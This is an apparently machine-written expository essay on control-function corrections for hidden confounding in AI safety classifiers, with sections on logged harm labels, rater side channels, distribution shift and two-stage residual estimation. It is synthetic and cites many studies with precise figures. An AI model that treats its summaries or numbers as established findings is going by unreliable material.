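# Control-function corrections for hidden confounding in AI safety classifiers

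## Safety classifiers, logged labels and hidden common causes

A control function is a statistical correction from econometrics for regressions in which an unrecorded factor influences both the input and the outcome. In such regressions, the fitted relation between the two partly reflects that factor. The analyst first estimates the hidden part of the input as the residual of a preliminary regression, then adds that residual to the main model as a stand-in for the missing factor.

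The same problem can arise in a safety classifier, a model that reads a text or conversation and outputs a probability or grade of harm. Developers often train these models on logged data, which are records from ordinary use of a system, with no experimental control over who wrote what or what people labelled. If a user's intent, for example, affects both the wording of a message and its label, the classifier learns that influence mixed with all the others, in the proportions found in the log.

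### How a log becomes a classifier

OpenAI's moderation model, a current example, returns an overall flag, a yes-or-no verdict for each of thirteen categories such as harassment or self-harm instructions, and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. According to OpenAI's developer guide, an application can request these scores in the same call that generates a reply from GPT-6.2 Astra, then filter the reply or send it to a person for review. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the training data as coming from a loop of de-identified real traffic, expert annotation and synthetic text.

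Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, give the details of that loop. They draw a large random sample of production text, mask personal information and score the sample with the latest version of the model. Some of the texts that go on to human labellers are a plain random draw, some have scores above a threshold, and some have scores close to 0.5, where the model is least certain. Annotators label them under written instructions. Auditors then recheck, for each category, ten texts that annotators labelled as undesired and ten that the model scored above 50%. All this selection is there because harm is rare: only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled included self-harm, so 10,000 random prompts would contain about four cases. (Selection causes a problem of its own, since labels then exist only for the texts somebody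 chose to review.)

A classifier like this is not trained on the written policy. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, the model has to infer the policy from what the flagged texts have in common, so it can learn anything that correlates with harm labels in the log, whether or not the policy mentions it. The announcement presents an alternative, a reasoning model that reads the policy when it is used. But OpenAI observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still perform better, and it runs small, fast classifiers before its own internal reasoning model to save time and computation.

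### One hidden cause, two shifts

A deployment shift is any difference between the distribution that produced the training log and the one the classifier meets in use. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a toxicity classifier under such a shift by moving it from one collection of comments to another that was built to be difficult. It caught 71% of the toxic items there, and updating it on well-chosen examples from the new collection raised recall to 85%. But the update needed fresh labels, and we can't tell from recall alone what kind of shift caused the misses.

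X is the input, meaning the text or some numerical features of it, and Y is the harm label. *Covariate shift* means that P(X) changes because different texts arrive. If this is the only change, the old relation between text and label still holds, and the developer can reweight the log to resemble the new traffic. *Concept shift* means that P(Y|X) changes, so the same text now has a different chance of a harm label and the old relation is out of date.

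A single hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that influences both X and Y, can produce both. In an invented example, X records only whether a message asks about a weapon, and Y records whether a reviewer labels it harmful. The log doesn't record which senders are hostile, but reviewers have some sense of it, perhaps from an account history that they see on screen but that isn't stored with the label. Hostile senders ask about weapons in 80% of their messages and other senders in 20%. Reviewers label 5% of the other senders' messages harmful when there is no weapon question. A weapon question adds 20 percentage points, whoever sends it, and a hostile sender adds 50. The hostile share of messages then rises from 20% in the training log to 50% in deployment, and nothing else changes. With 1,000 messages in each period, the harm labels are as follows.

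| | Training log (200 hostile, 800 other) | Deployment (500 hostile, 500 other) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about a weapon | 120 of 160 hostile + 40 of 160 other = 160 of 320 (50%) | 300 of 400 hostile + 25 of 100 other = 325 of 500 (65%) |
| Does not ask | 22 of 40 hostile + 32 of 640 other = 54 of 680 (8%) | 55 of 100 hostile + 20 of 400 other = 75 of 500 (15%) |

Between the log and deployment, weapon questions rise from 32% to 50% of messages, which is covariate shift, and the harm rate among them rises from 50% to 65%, which is concept shift. A classifier that had learned the log perfectly would predict about 290 harm labels in deployment, but reviewers would assign 400. Reweighting the log wouldn't help, because its harm rates, 50% for weapon questions and 8% for other messages, are both wrong for the new traffic.

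Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) describe the general case in *When Shift Happens*. When an unobserved variable causes both X and Y, a change in its distribution can change P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X) all at once, but the distribution of X and Y given that variable stays fixed. In the table, the rates within each group of senders stay fixed. For example, 75% of hostile weapon questions get a harm label in both periods. The log doesn't record which group a sender belongs to, so an analyst can't condition on it.

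Testing the classifier on held-out messages from the same log won't reveal the problem either. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) built text datasets in which an unobserved coin flip influenced the label and also decided which telltale feature went into the text. At test time they reversed the feature but left the link between coin and label unchanged. They did the same with two other sources of spurious correlation, on three datasets each, and compared ordinary training with a method that penalises features whose link to the label varies between data sources. Ordinary training scored 2.2 to 11.7 points higher on data like the training set, but 6.9 to 58.1 points lower after the reversal. The texts were book reviews, news and film plots, and a complete reversal is harsher than most changes in real traffic, so the size of the gap shouldn't carry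 over to moderation. But there too, the shortcut will probably look like an improvement until the data shift.

### The model and its notation

Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Boosted Control Functions*, adapt the econometric model to prediction under shift. It has two equations:

X = M0 Z + V

Y = f0(X) + U

Z is the *instrument*, a recorded source of variation that changes the input and is independent of the hidden confounder. In the classical definition, it also affects the label only through the input. An instrument could be a change to an app's suggested wording, made on a date unrelated to who is writing. The matrix M0 describes how strongly Z moves each feature of the text, and V is the part of X that Z leaves unexplained. The *structural function* f0 describes how the label responds to the input when the hidden confounder is held fixed, and U is the rest of the label.

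The causal graph has an arrow from Z to X and another from X to Y. The hidden confounder, H, has arrows to both X and Y. No arrow runs directly from Z to Y, and none connects Z with H. In the simplest case, V is a multiple of H plus some noise, and U is another multiple of H plus separate noise. U and V then correlate because they share H. This makes a correction conceivable, because V can be estimated from a log that contains X and Z, and it provides some information about the part of U that comes from H.

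An input that correlates with U is *endogenous*. What an ordinary classifier learns is

E[Y | X] = f0(X) + E[U | X],

and endogeneity means that the last term isn't constant. The table has numbers for each piece. Averaged over the senders in the training log, f0 is 35% for a weapon question and 15% otherwise. U averages +40 points for hostile senders and −10 for the others, which comes to zero over the whole log. But half the weapon questions come from hostile senders, so among those U averages +15, and 35 + 15 gives the 50% in the table. Among the remaining messages U averages about −7, which gives the 8%. The uncorrected predictor therefore shows a gap of 42 points between the two kinds of message, where the weapon question itself accounts for 20.

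A larger log of the same kind would not remove the bias. With ten million messages, the estimated gap would settle more tightly around 42, because a larger sample shrinks random error but does not change E[U | X], which is a property of the population that the log samples from. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, describe the same problem in logs where users pick a language model and then rate its output. A reader who likes concise prose may choose a model known for it and also rate that model more favourably, so a comparison of average ratings mixes different groups of readers. In their design, only a randomised experiment supplies scores free of this bias, and without one no amount of log data identifies how good each model is. Using an instrument is an attempt to find something close to such an experiment already inside the log. The method depends on whether a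 safety log contains one, which is a hard question.

If f0 can be recovered, the distribution of its errors stays the same when the distribution of Z changes. This is because the errors are Y − f0(X) = U, and Gnecco and colleagues assume that Z is independent of the pair (U, V). The uncorrected predictor's error distribution can change, because the same text x can arise from different combinations of Z and V. A change in the distribution of Z alters which values of V typically lie behind x, and E[U | X = x] changes with them. In this model, concept shift can therefore occur even when the hidden factor is exactly as common as before.

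### A reader's verdict or a user's purpose

So far, Y has been a label that someone assigned after reading the text. People also use "harmful" to describe the purpose a user had before typing anything, and the difference is decisive for a control function.

*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) sorts language tasks by whether the text or the label came first. In causal learning, a model predicts an effect from its cause; in anticausal learning, it predicts a cause from its effect. Intent classification can be either. If writers reveal their intent and then write, the intent causes the text, but if other people annotate the finished text, the text causes the annotation. OpenAI's moderation model has a category called "self-harm/intent", for content in which the speaker expresses that they are harming themselves or intend to. Although the name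 refers to intent, an annotator's label for this category is a reader's judgment of what the text expresses.

Card and Smith (2018), in *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations*, made a similar distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic labels, and Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, explain what each implies under shift. With extrinsic labels, the text determines the label, and P(Y|X) is stable. With intrinsic labels, an opinion or purpose determines the text, so P(X|Y) is stable and P(Y|X) changes whenever the purpose becomes more or less common. The invented messages also show this if hostility is the target instead of the confounder. Hostile senders write as they did before, but the hostile share of weapon questions rises from 50% (160 of 320) to 80% (400 of 500). Wu and Resnick used a classifier's scores to estimate how common toxic comments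 were on three platforms. They point out that assuming a stable relation from score to label makes any change over time look smaller, while assuming stable scores within each class makes it look larger.

The control-function model has its arrow running from X to Y, so it fits the reader's verdict directly. Edit the message and the verdict may change, which gives f0 something to describe. (The text is only part of the cause, of course. If it were all of it there would be no confounding to correct.)

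Now suppose Y is the user's purpose and Z is an outside nudge that changes how people word their messages but not what they intend. Y then doesn't respond to the part of X that Z moves, so f0 gives every text the same probability of harm. This is correct as a causal statement, since rewording a person's message doesn't change their purpose, but it makes f0 useless as a classifier. All the evidence of purpose in the text is in V, the part the correction treats as contamination. A log could easily contain both kinds of label, such as reviewers' grades and purposes that users later admitted, and pooling them would leave f0 without a clear meaning. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) advises people who collect language data to annotate the causal direction, and safety logs seem to me a good case for doing so.

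Even for readers' verdicts, f0 protects only against changes in Z that leave the joint distribution of U and V fixed. In the table, the hostile share rose, which changes U. The true f0 would predict 35% for weapon questions in deployment, where reviewers flag 65%, so it would do worse than the uncorrected prediction of 50%. A correct estimate of the text's effect therefore does not guarantee an accurate prediction. Does adding a first-stage residual to a safety classifier give predictions that stay valid after deployment, and if so, after which shifts?

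## How a hidden factor enters logged harm data

Suppose that labellers see exactly the text that the classifier will see, and that texts are assigned to them at random. The author's intent can then affect the label only through the words. A hostile sender may write differently from a curious one, but if both write the same message, the labeller can't tell them apart, and both messages have the same chance of a harm label. The hidden confounder H still has an arrow to X but none to Y, so E[U | X] is constant, the ordinary classifier already learns f0, and a control function would have nothing to correct.

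Confounding needs a side channel, a path from the hidden factor to the label that doesn't run through the recorded text. The developer can look for one without statistics by listing what the labeller could see, what the log stored and how each text reached its labeller. A side channel is easy to miss when the classifier works on a shortened or summarised version of the message, because a labeller who read the whole message knew more than X contains.

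A developer who finds a side channel still has to decide whether to remove its influence. In the invented log, f0 was 35% for a weapon question and the logged rate was 50%. If hostile senders' questions lead to more harm, the extra 15 points are real information, and 50% is the better warning as long as the mix of senders stays the same. If reviewers are just harsher on accounts with an old complaint, the 15 points are labelling error, and a developer would want to remove them. Both cases produce the same correlation between X and U, so the developer can't distinguish them from the log. Someone has to ask whether, for the same text, the hidden factor changes the harm itself or only the label.

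### Disagreement between raters is not enough

People disagree a great deal about identical comments. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked 17,280 people to rate 20 random comments each from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, without the surrounding conversation. Five people rated each comment on a five-point scale, and all five agreed on only 15% of the 107,620 comments. (The sample deliberately favoured comments of the kind that had divided raters in a pilot, so ordinary traffic should produce more agreement.)

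Some of the disagreement was associated with raters' identities and experiences. With other traits held constant, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ raters as for others. If other raters called a comment toxic 30% of the time, LGBTQ+ raters would do so about 41% of the time. The odds were 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content as for those who had not, and 0.78 times as high for people who had witnessed it as for those who had not.

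None of this confounds a log if comments go to raters at random, because a rater's history is then unrelated to the comment's wording. It does affect what f0 means, since f0 is the average response of one particular pool of raters. Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) showed this early on with Wikipedia comments in *Like trainer, like bot?*. Classifiers trained on men's labels caught 46% of the comments that men had called toxic and 42% of those that women had. Classifiers trained on women's labels caught 47% and 43%, respectively. The share caught depended more on whose labels were used for testing than on whose were used for training. P(Y|X) could therefore change when a platform changes its rater pool, even with no hidden confounder in the log.

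In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), each of 100 people scored all 150 prompts for harm, so raters could not be matched to particular texts. Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variance in scores, while raters' traits explained 2%, or 7% with interactions among the traits. Traits also had small interactions with prompts. For example, political affiliation changed how much weight people gave to harm to children. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that annotators' biases depended on who the target of the speech was. The equation Y = f0(X) + U cannot represent these interactions, because in it a rater shifts the score by the same number of points for every text.

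Averaging over raters also distorts results more when raters choose between two replies than when they grade each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard preference learning ranks each option by its average chance of beating the others, a rule known as the Borda count. In one of their examples, 60% of people value option A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, while 90% value option B at 3 and the rest value it at 1. Everyone values option C at 2. A has a higher average value than B, 6 against 2.8, and wins 60% of its contests with B. But B beats C more often than A does, so the learned model ranks B first, whereas an ordinary regression on grades would have recovered the averages.

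### When the author supplies the label

The most direct side channel exists when the same person writes the text and labels the result, because whatever that person wanted can affect both. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) lists review sentiment among the anticausal tasks. The reviewer's opinion comes first and leads to both the words and the star rating. Preference clicks and users' reports about a chatbot's replies have much the same structure.

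Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would put a heart on a reply. Users did this for about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation warmly. The trained model sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals because users seldom put a heart on any refusal. Filtering such cases out of the training data with a small safety classifier helped only marginally. Meta instead relied on a separate safety model, trained on expert annotators' labels, to counter the effect.

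If a developer read these clicks as evidence about harm, the author's purpose would mostly add systematic error, because someone who wants a dangerous answer is more likely to approve of getting it and to resent a refusal. Removing that influence is desirable. Reports are more mixed, because a user who reports that a chatbot's diet advice made an eating disorder worse knows something about harm that no outside reader could learn from the text.

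Votes also reflect influences unrelated to purpose. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site where people write prompts and vote between two models' answers, and it lists length, tone, formatting and response time as possible biases. Response time isn't in the text of an answer, but each model has its own speed and writing style, so impatience with a slow model could count against its style, which is also labelling error.

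Red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, often grade their own attempts. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers, whom they assigned to models at random. After each conversation, the worker rated from 0 to 4 how successfully they had made the assistant say something bad. Three reviewers then rated a sample of 1,000 attacks. Agreement among all four raters, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.32, or 0.49 after reducing the ratings to success or failure. Agreement among the three reviewers alone was modestly higher, at most 0.55. Attackers may judge partly by what they were trying to get, which would help explain the difference, but a difference this small is weak evidence.

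An attacker's private knowledge could be real information, for instance if they recognise that an innocent-looking reply contains what they were after. It could also be wrong, since Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure the workers had the expertise to judge answers about explosives or drugs.

To record intent that would otherwise be hidden, Ganguli and colleagues had workers type a short description of their plan before each attack. They scored these descriptions for harmfulness and controlled for the scores in their analysis, and the main results held. Once intent is in the log, an analyst can treat it as an ordinary input. If a log mixes reviewers' verdicts with users' clicks, a developer can at least store who supplied each label.

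### When the labeller sees more than the classifier

Reviewers may have an account history, earlier turns or a user profile on screen. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much a profile can change a safety rating. They collected advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another OpenAI model, o3, rate its safety from 1 to 7. Without a profile, the replies scored about 5, which the scale describes as safe. When o3 also saw the profile of a highly vulnerable user, the same replies scored about 3, or somewhat unsafe. For users with low vulnerability, the scores were 5 to 6. The two-point drop is a rough figure because the team hadn't validated o3's ratings against human experts, but scores dropped for all three models on both subjects.

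The hidden factor here is the user's vulnerability, which carries real information about harm. Advice to cut calories sharply is more dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, however it looks to a reader who doesn't know about the disorder. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the user to each prompt, choosing either those that users said they would be most likely to mention or those that professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither choice fully closed the gap. So the text would show only part of a user's vulnerability, while a labeller with the profile sees all of it, which makes vulnerability a hidden confounder. An uncorrected classifier could use the partial traces as a warning, and a correction that removed them would discard useful information.

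Earlier turns have weaker and less consistent effects. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) compared labels for 10,000 posts from raters who saw the preceding post and raters who didn't. Most scores stayed the same, and where they changed, context usually made the post seem less toxic. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) mostly found shifts in the same direction, but also describes an earlier study where 5% of 250 labels flipped, mostly towards toxic. The preceding post can act as a confounder because people answer an insult differently from a question, and raters who can see the insult read the answer differently. Most of this effect on the labels is probably real information about harm. The platform usually has the preceding post on record, so the developer can give it to the classifier instead of estimating it.

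Human and model labellers use context differently. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) measured how much more likely a reply is to be toxic if it answers a toxic comment. The ratio was 2.48 when human raters saw each reply alone and 3.36 when they also saw the comment it answered. Showing the comment lowered the ratio for every language model tested. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as safety judges and found that they could learn from new information but were unlikely to change a verdict when the context contradicted their priors. (The judge in the vulnerability experiment did change its verdict, perhaps because models already tend to be more careful with fragile users.) A judge that ignores context narrows the side channel but also loses any information the context contains about harm.

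### When routing matches texts with labellers

Platforms can also send texts to different reviewers according to language, topic or policy area. Suppose one team would label 30% of borderline messages harmful and another would label 10% of the same messages harmful. The stricter team gets 90% of the Polish messages and 10% of the Spanish ones, and the other team gets the rest. The logged harm rate will be 28% for Polish and 12% for Spanish, even if the messages are equally harmful. If the teams differ only in strictness, the 16-point gap is labelling error. If the stricter team recognises coded terms that the other team misses, its higher rate partly reflects real harm, and the other team's labels need correcting.

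A control function helps with only some kinds of routing. If the language of a message alone determines the chance that each team reads it, the team is a consequence of the text. An instrument that changed the language would also change the team, so the estimate of f0 would still include the difference in strictness between the teams. The developer needs to log the team and send some messages of each kind to both. But if an unrecorded attribute of the account, such as its country, influences how people write and also decides which team reads their messages, that attribute is a hidden confounder of the kind the model describes, and a residual might stand in for it.

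In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human choices between pairs of chatbot replies, the labelling standard is also correlated with the kind of text. People chose the more helpful reply in one subset and the less harmful one in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues noticed that most prompts in the helpfulness subset were harmless requests, while most in the harmlessness subset were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Models trained on both subsets learned to recognise the kind of prompt and apply the corresponding standard. To remove this correlation, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 label a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When they gave GPT-3.5 the original labeller's standard, it agreed with the labeller 63% of the time, which they describe as similar to the agreement between researchers and annotators on the original data.

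### An experiment with a known objective

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, used this relabelled data to measure how confounding affects a trained model. They considered people who write their own prompts and then judge the replies, so that a single objective C, either helpfulness or harmlessness, shapes both. The parameter ρ was the share of training examples in which the prompt came from the subset that matched the objective. At ρ = 1 every prompt matched, as in the original data, and at ρ = 0.5 prompt type and objective were unrelated.

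The experiment used six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, with ρ ranging from 0.5 to 1 and both objectives equally common. The task was to predict which of two replies the labeller had preferred, so guessing would score 50%. Test examples were either consistent, with matching prompt and objective, or inconsistent, such as a helpfulness judgment on a prompt written to provoke harm.

All three model designs started from the same fixed numerical representation of the text, produced by the language model Llama 3 8B:

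- The *Base* model adds the objective to that representation and passes both through one small network.
- The *Multihead* model first processes the text without the objective, then sends the result to one of two output layers, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.
- The *Adversarial* model adds to Multihead a second network that tries to guess the objective from the processed text. Training rewards the main network for making the guess fail, which pushes it to drop traces of prompt type.

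Accuracy on the test examples, in per cent, was as follows.

| ρ | Base, inconsistent | Multihead, inconsistent | Adversarial, inconsistent | Base, consistent | Multihead, consistent | Adversarial, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 60.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
| 0.6 | 59.6 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 61.3 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| 0.7 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| 0.8 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
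| 0.9 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| 1.0 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 64.1 | 67.9 | 68.4 |

At ρ = 1, every model scored 64% to 68% on consistent examples but below 55% on inconsistent ones, not much better than guessing. The training data contained no helpfulness judgments on provocative prompts, so the models had no way to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the objective. More sophisticated model designs didn't help, and the Adversarial model did worst.

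As ρ fell, accuracy on inconsistent examples rose for all three models. The Adversarial model reached 58.9% when a tenth of the training examples were inconsistent, and 63.7% at ρ = 0.5, but it lost about two points on consistent examples. Its lead over Multihead was under one point at ρ = 0.5 and 2.7 points at ρ = 0.8, so the extra network was worth adding when confounding was strong but some inconsistent examples remained.

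GPT-3.5 labelled the inconsistent examples, so the labeller changed along with the objective. This probably explains some of the gap between consistent and inconsistent accuracy. For Multihead, the gap widened from 3 points at ρ = 0.5 to 14 points at ρ = 1. But at ρ = 1 the models had never trained on GPT-3.5's counterfactual labels, so even the widening may not be due to the objective alone.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar gave the objective to every model. Multihead needs it to choose an output layer, and Adversarial needs it to train the guessing network, so neither design can run on a safety log that doesn't record intent. The experiment shows the damage confounding does and how much a recorded objective helps when the data contain some mismatches, but it doesn't show how to correct for an unobserved factor. They make the same point about real users, and suggest asking people to explain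 their choices or inferring their objectives from demographics and past behaviour.

Accuracy can fall after a distribution shift even without a hidden confounder. In one experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar made the label depend only on how truthful a reply was and how well it followed instructions, with no user-specific factor. They raised the correlation between the two qualities in training from 0 to 0.9, then tested on pairs in which one reply was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Accuracy on these pairs fell from 64.5% to 57.8%, while accuracy on data like the training set fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. Because correlated features alone can cause such a drop, a developer has to examine how the labels were produced to find out whether a hidden factor is also involved.

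### Errors that follow the wording

A log can pass the side-channel test and still have bad labels. Yue and Vance compared language models with crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments, which the crowd had rated one at a time without context. Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single crowd rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

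Replies deeper in a thread address people more often, which made toxicity appear to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of depth under Haiku's labels. Under the crowd's labels, it fell by 0.12 points per level. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed two thirds of the false rise, while showing Haiku the parent comment increased it. Overall agreement with human labels was a poor way to detect this error. When Haiku and Google's open model Gemma each flagged as many comments as the crowd did, Haiku agreed with the crowd more than Gemma did, but toxicity rose with depth only under Haiku's labels.

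Human ratings can depend on wording too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists pairs of prompts from the PluriHarms data that ask for much the same thing in different words. Two requests to override a reactor's boron controls got harm ratings of 100 and 0, and two versions of a question about reverse-engineering an app got 93 and 12. These pairs were hand-picked, so they don't show how common such large differences are.

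*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) states the condition that these errors break, which is that a regression on model-made labels is unbiased only if the labelling error averages zero at every value of the inputs. A hidden confounder breaks a similar condition, but Haiku's error is a response to the text itself. An instrument that led people to write "you" more often would also lead Haiku to flag them more often, and a control function would correctly estimate that "you" raises the chance of a flag. The bias would be part of f0, so the correction would leave it in place.

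## Estimating the hidden factor from a first-stage residual

James Heckman and Richard Robb introduced control functions in a 1985 paper on measuring the effects of interventions, although the principle is older. The analyst regresses X on the instrument Z, keeps the residual V, and regresses Y on X and V. Because Z is independent of the hidden confounder, all of the confounder's effect on X remains in V.

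### A worked example

Suppose a platform assigns each conversation at random to one of many versions of its assistant. The versions differ in how much practical detail they give by default, and Z is that default level. X is how operationally detailed the reply turns out to be. Some users push for more detail than the default and others settle for less, and V is the difference this makes. The log doesn't record V. Y is a severity grade from a labeller who sees the account history next to the reply. The history shows how persistent the user has been, and labellers grade the same reply more severely when the user pushed harder for it. In numbers,

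X = Z + V

Y = X + V + e

where Z, V and e are independent standard normal variables, so each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. (Zero stands for the average, so a reply with X = −1 is less detailed than most.) The last term, e, covers everything else that affects the grade. One more unit of detail adds one point, so f0(X) = X. The unexplained part of the label is U = V + e, which correlates with X because both contain V.

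Z and V have the same variance, so on average half of any extra detail comes from the user, and E[V | X] = X/2. Regressing Y on X alone therefore gives the uncorrected predictor X + X/2, which has a slope of 1.5.

Two replies both have X = 2. The first came from a version with a default of 2, and its user didn't push. The second came from a version with a default of 0, and its user pushed for two units more. Labellers give replies like the first an average grade of 2 and replies like the second an average grade of 4, but the uncorrected predictor predicts 3 for both.

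The first stage separates them. Regressing X on Z gives a slope of 1, and the residual, X − Z, is V. Regressing Y on X and V then gives coefficients of 1 and 1, because Y is X + V plus noise unrelated to either. The coefficient on X is the effect of detail with the user's pushing held fixed, and the coefficient on V is what the pushing adds through the labeller's view of the account. If Z won't be available when the classifier is in use, V can't be computed, so the developer keeps only the f0 part. Whether that makes the classifier's predictions better or worse depends on what has changed since the log was recorded.

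### Deriving the second step

In general, the two steps are

V = X − E[X | Z]

E[Y | X, V] = f0(X) + E[U | V]

The term E[U | V] is the control function, the average unexplained part of the label at each value of the residual. (Usage varies. *Control Function Methods in Applied Econometrics*, a 2015 overview by Wooldridge, applies the name to the added variable itself, in a definition that *Weak Identification in Discrete Choice Models* (2020) quotes.) The second line follows from the outcome equation, Y = f0(X) + U, through three equalities:

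- E[Y | X, Z] = f0(X) + E[U | X, Z]. This assumes that the outcome equation is right, so that U simply adds to f0(X) and Z has no effect on the label except through X.
- E[U | X, Z] = E[U | V, Z]. This is arithmetic. For a given Z, X and V differ by a known amount, E[X | Z], so knowing one is the same as knowing the other.
- E[U | V, Z] = E[U | V]. This assumes that among conversations with the same residual, U has the same average whatever the value of Z.

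The right-hand side now contains only X and V, so it is also the average of Y given X and V.

The assumption about U and Z holds whenever Z is independent of the pair (U, V), as in the example. The assumption is strong, and Kim and Petrin (2011) object that it is hard to motivate in many economic settings (*A New Control Function Approach for Non-Parametric Regressions with Endogenous Variables*). Random assignment makes it easier to defend, because persistent users can't choose the more detailed versions. But random assignment doesn't guarantee it, since the same residual could still mean different things under different versions.

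None of this determines the shape of f0 or of the control function. The standard approach, described in Imbens and Wooldridge's lecture notes *Control Function and Related Methods* (2007), assumes that E[U | V] is linear in V, so a single coefficient on V is enough. Newey, Powell and Vella (1999), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Triangular Simultaneous Equations Models*, estimated the curves in both steps from the data, approximating each with a series of simple functions, and applied the method to the relation between hourly wages and annual hours worked. The data determine f0 only up to a constant, because adding a constant to f0 and subtracting it from the control function leaves the fit unchanged. Setting the control function's average over the log to zero fixes that constant.

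If the log records another variable that affects both the text and the label, such as the language of the conversation, the analyst includes it in both steps. The instrument must then supply variation that this variable doesn't explain.

Estimating free-form curves also requires an instrument with many values. If the platform has only two versions, with defaults of −1 and 1, a reply with detail x has a residual of either x + 1 or x − 1. Adding any wave that repeats every two units to the control function and subtracting the matching wave from f0 leaves their sum unchanged at every point in the log, so no amount of data could rule the wave out. Assuming that f0 is a straight line or a low-order polynomial does rule it out. *Identification of treatment effects under limited exogenous variation* (2025) gives conditions under which restrictions of this sort are enough. With only a few assistant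 versions, the estimate therefore depends partly on the formula the analyst picked.

### Residuals or fitted values

Two-stage least squares, the best-known way to use an instrument, replaces X in the second step with its fitted value from Z, which in the example is Z itself. Substituting X = Z + V into the outcome equation gives Y = Z + 2V + e, so regressing Y on Z gives a slope of 1, the same as the coefficient on X when V is in the regression. Imbens and Wooldridge point out that the two methods always give identical estimates when both steps are linear.

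The two regressions differ when f0 is curved. Suppose detail affects severity only by adding two points once it exceeds 1, perhaps because the reply then contains enough to act on. Under a version with a default of 1, every reply has a fitted value of 1, but half the replies exceed the threshold, so detail adds one point on average. With a default of 0, 16% of replies exceed it and the average addition is 0.32 points. With a default of 2, 84% exceed it and the average addition is 1.68 points. A regression on fitted values would fit a gentle slope through these averages, although the true response is a step. A regression on the actual X and the residual compares replies with the same V on either side of the threshold, so it can recover the step.

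Substituting the fitted value is a problem when the second step is nonlinear, because the average response to varying detail differs from the response to average detail. Econometricians sometimes call this substitution a "forbidden regression". In *Two-stage residual inclusion estimation*, Terza, Basu and Rathouz (2008) proved for a general class of parametric models, some of them nonlinear, that adding the residual gives a consistent estimate, one that approaches the true value as the sample grows, and that substituting the fitted value does not. They also noted that many prominent studies in health economics had used the inconsistent method. Medical statisticians still prefer the residual when the second step is nonlinear. For example, *Mixed-effects two-stage residual inclusion methods for individual patient data meta-analysis* uses it in a model of survival times.

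Later work has been more cautious about what this consistency requires. The proof in *Control Function Instrumental Variable Estimation of Nonlinear Causal Effect Models* (2016) assumes that the analyst has specified the first stage correctly. Two-stage least squares needs weaker assumptions. If f0 contains both X and X², an analyst can use Z and Z² as instruments for them, which requires only that the instruments move both terms and that U averages zero at every value of Z. Imbens and Wooldridge show that the usual control function for the same model also needs E[X | Z] to be linear in Z and E[U | V] to be linear in V. But its estimates are probably more precise, perhaps much more so, because it corrects for confounding in both X and X² with one residual.

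I think the residual is still the better choice for a safety classifier, since severity is unlikely to rise in a straight line with every feature of a text. But the developer has to check the first stage as carefully as the classifier itself. (With yes-or-no labels, there is the further complication that noise left over after including V changes the scale of the coefficients.)

### When the first stage is not additive

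Subtracting E[X | Z] assumes a user's push adds the same amount of detail under every version. Suppose a terse version gives two steps of instructions on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and a detailed version gives six, with a standard deviation of 3. A user who pushes harder than 84% of others gets three steps from the terse version or nine from the detailed one. The residual is 1 in the first case and 3 in the second, even though the user pushes equally hard in both.

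Imbens and Newey (2009), in *Identification and Estimation of Triangular Simultaneous Equations Models Without Additivity*, use the reply's rank instead:

V = F(X | Z)

This is the share of replies from the same version that are no more detailed than this one. It equals 0.84 in both cases.

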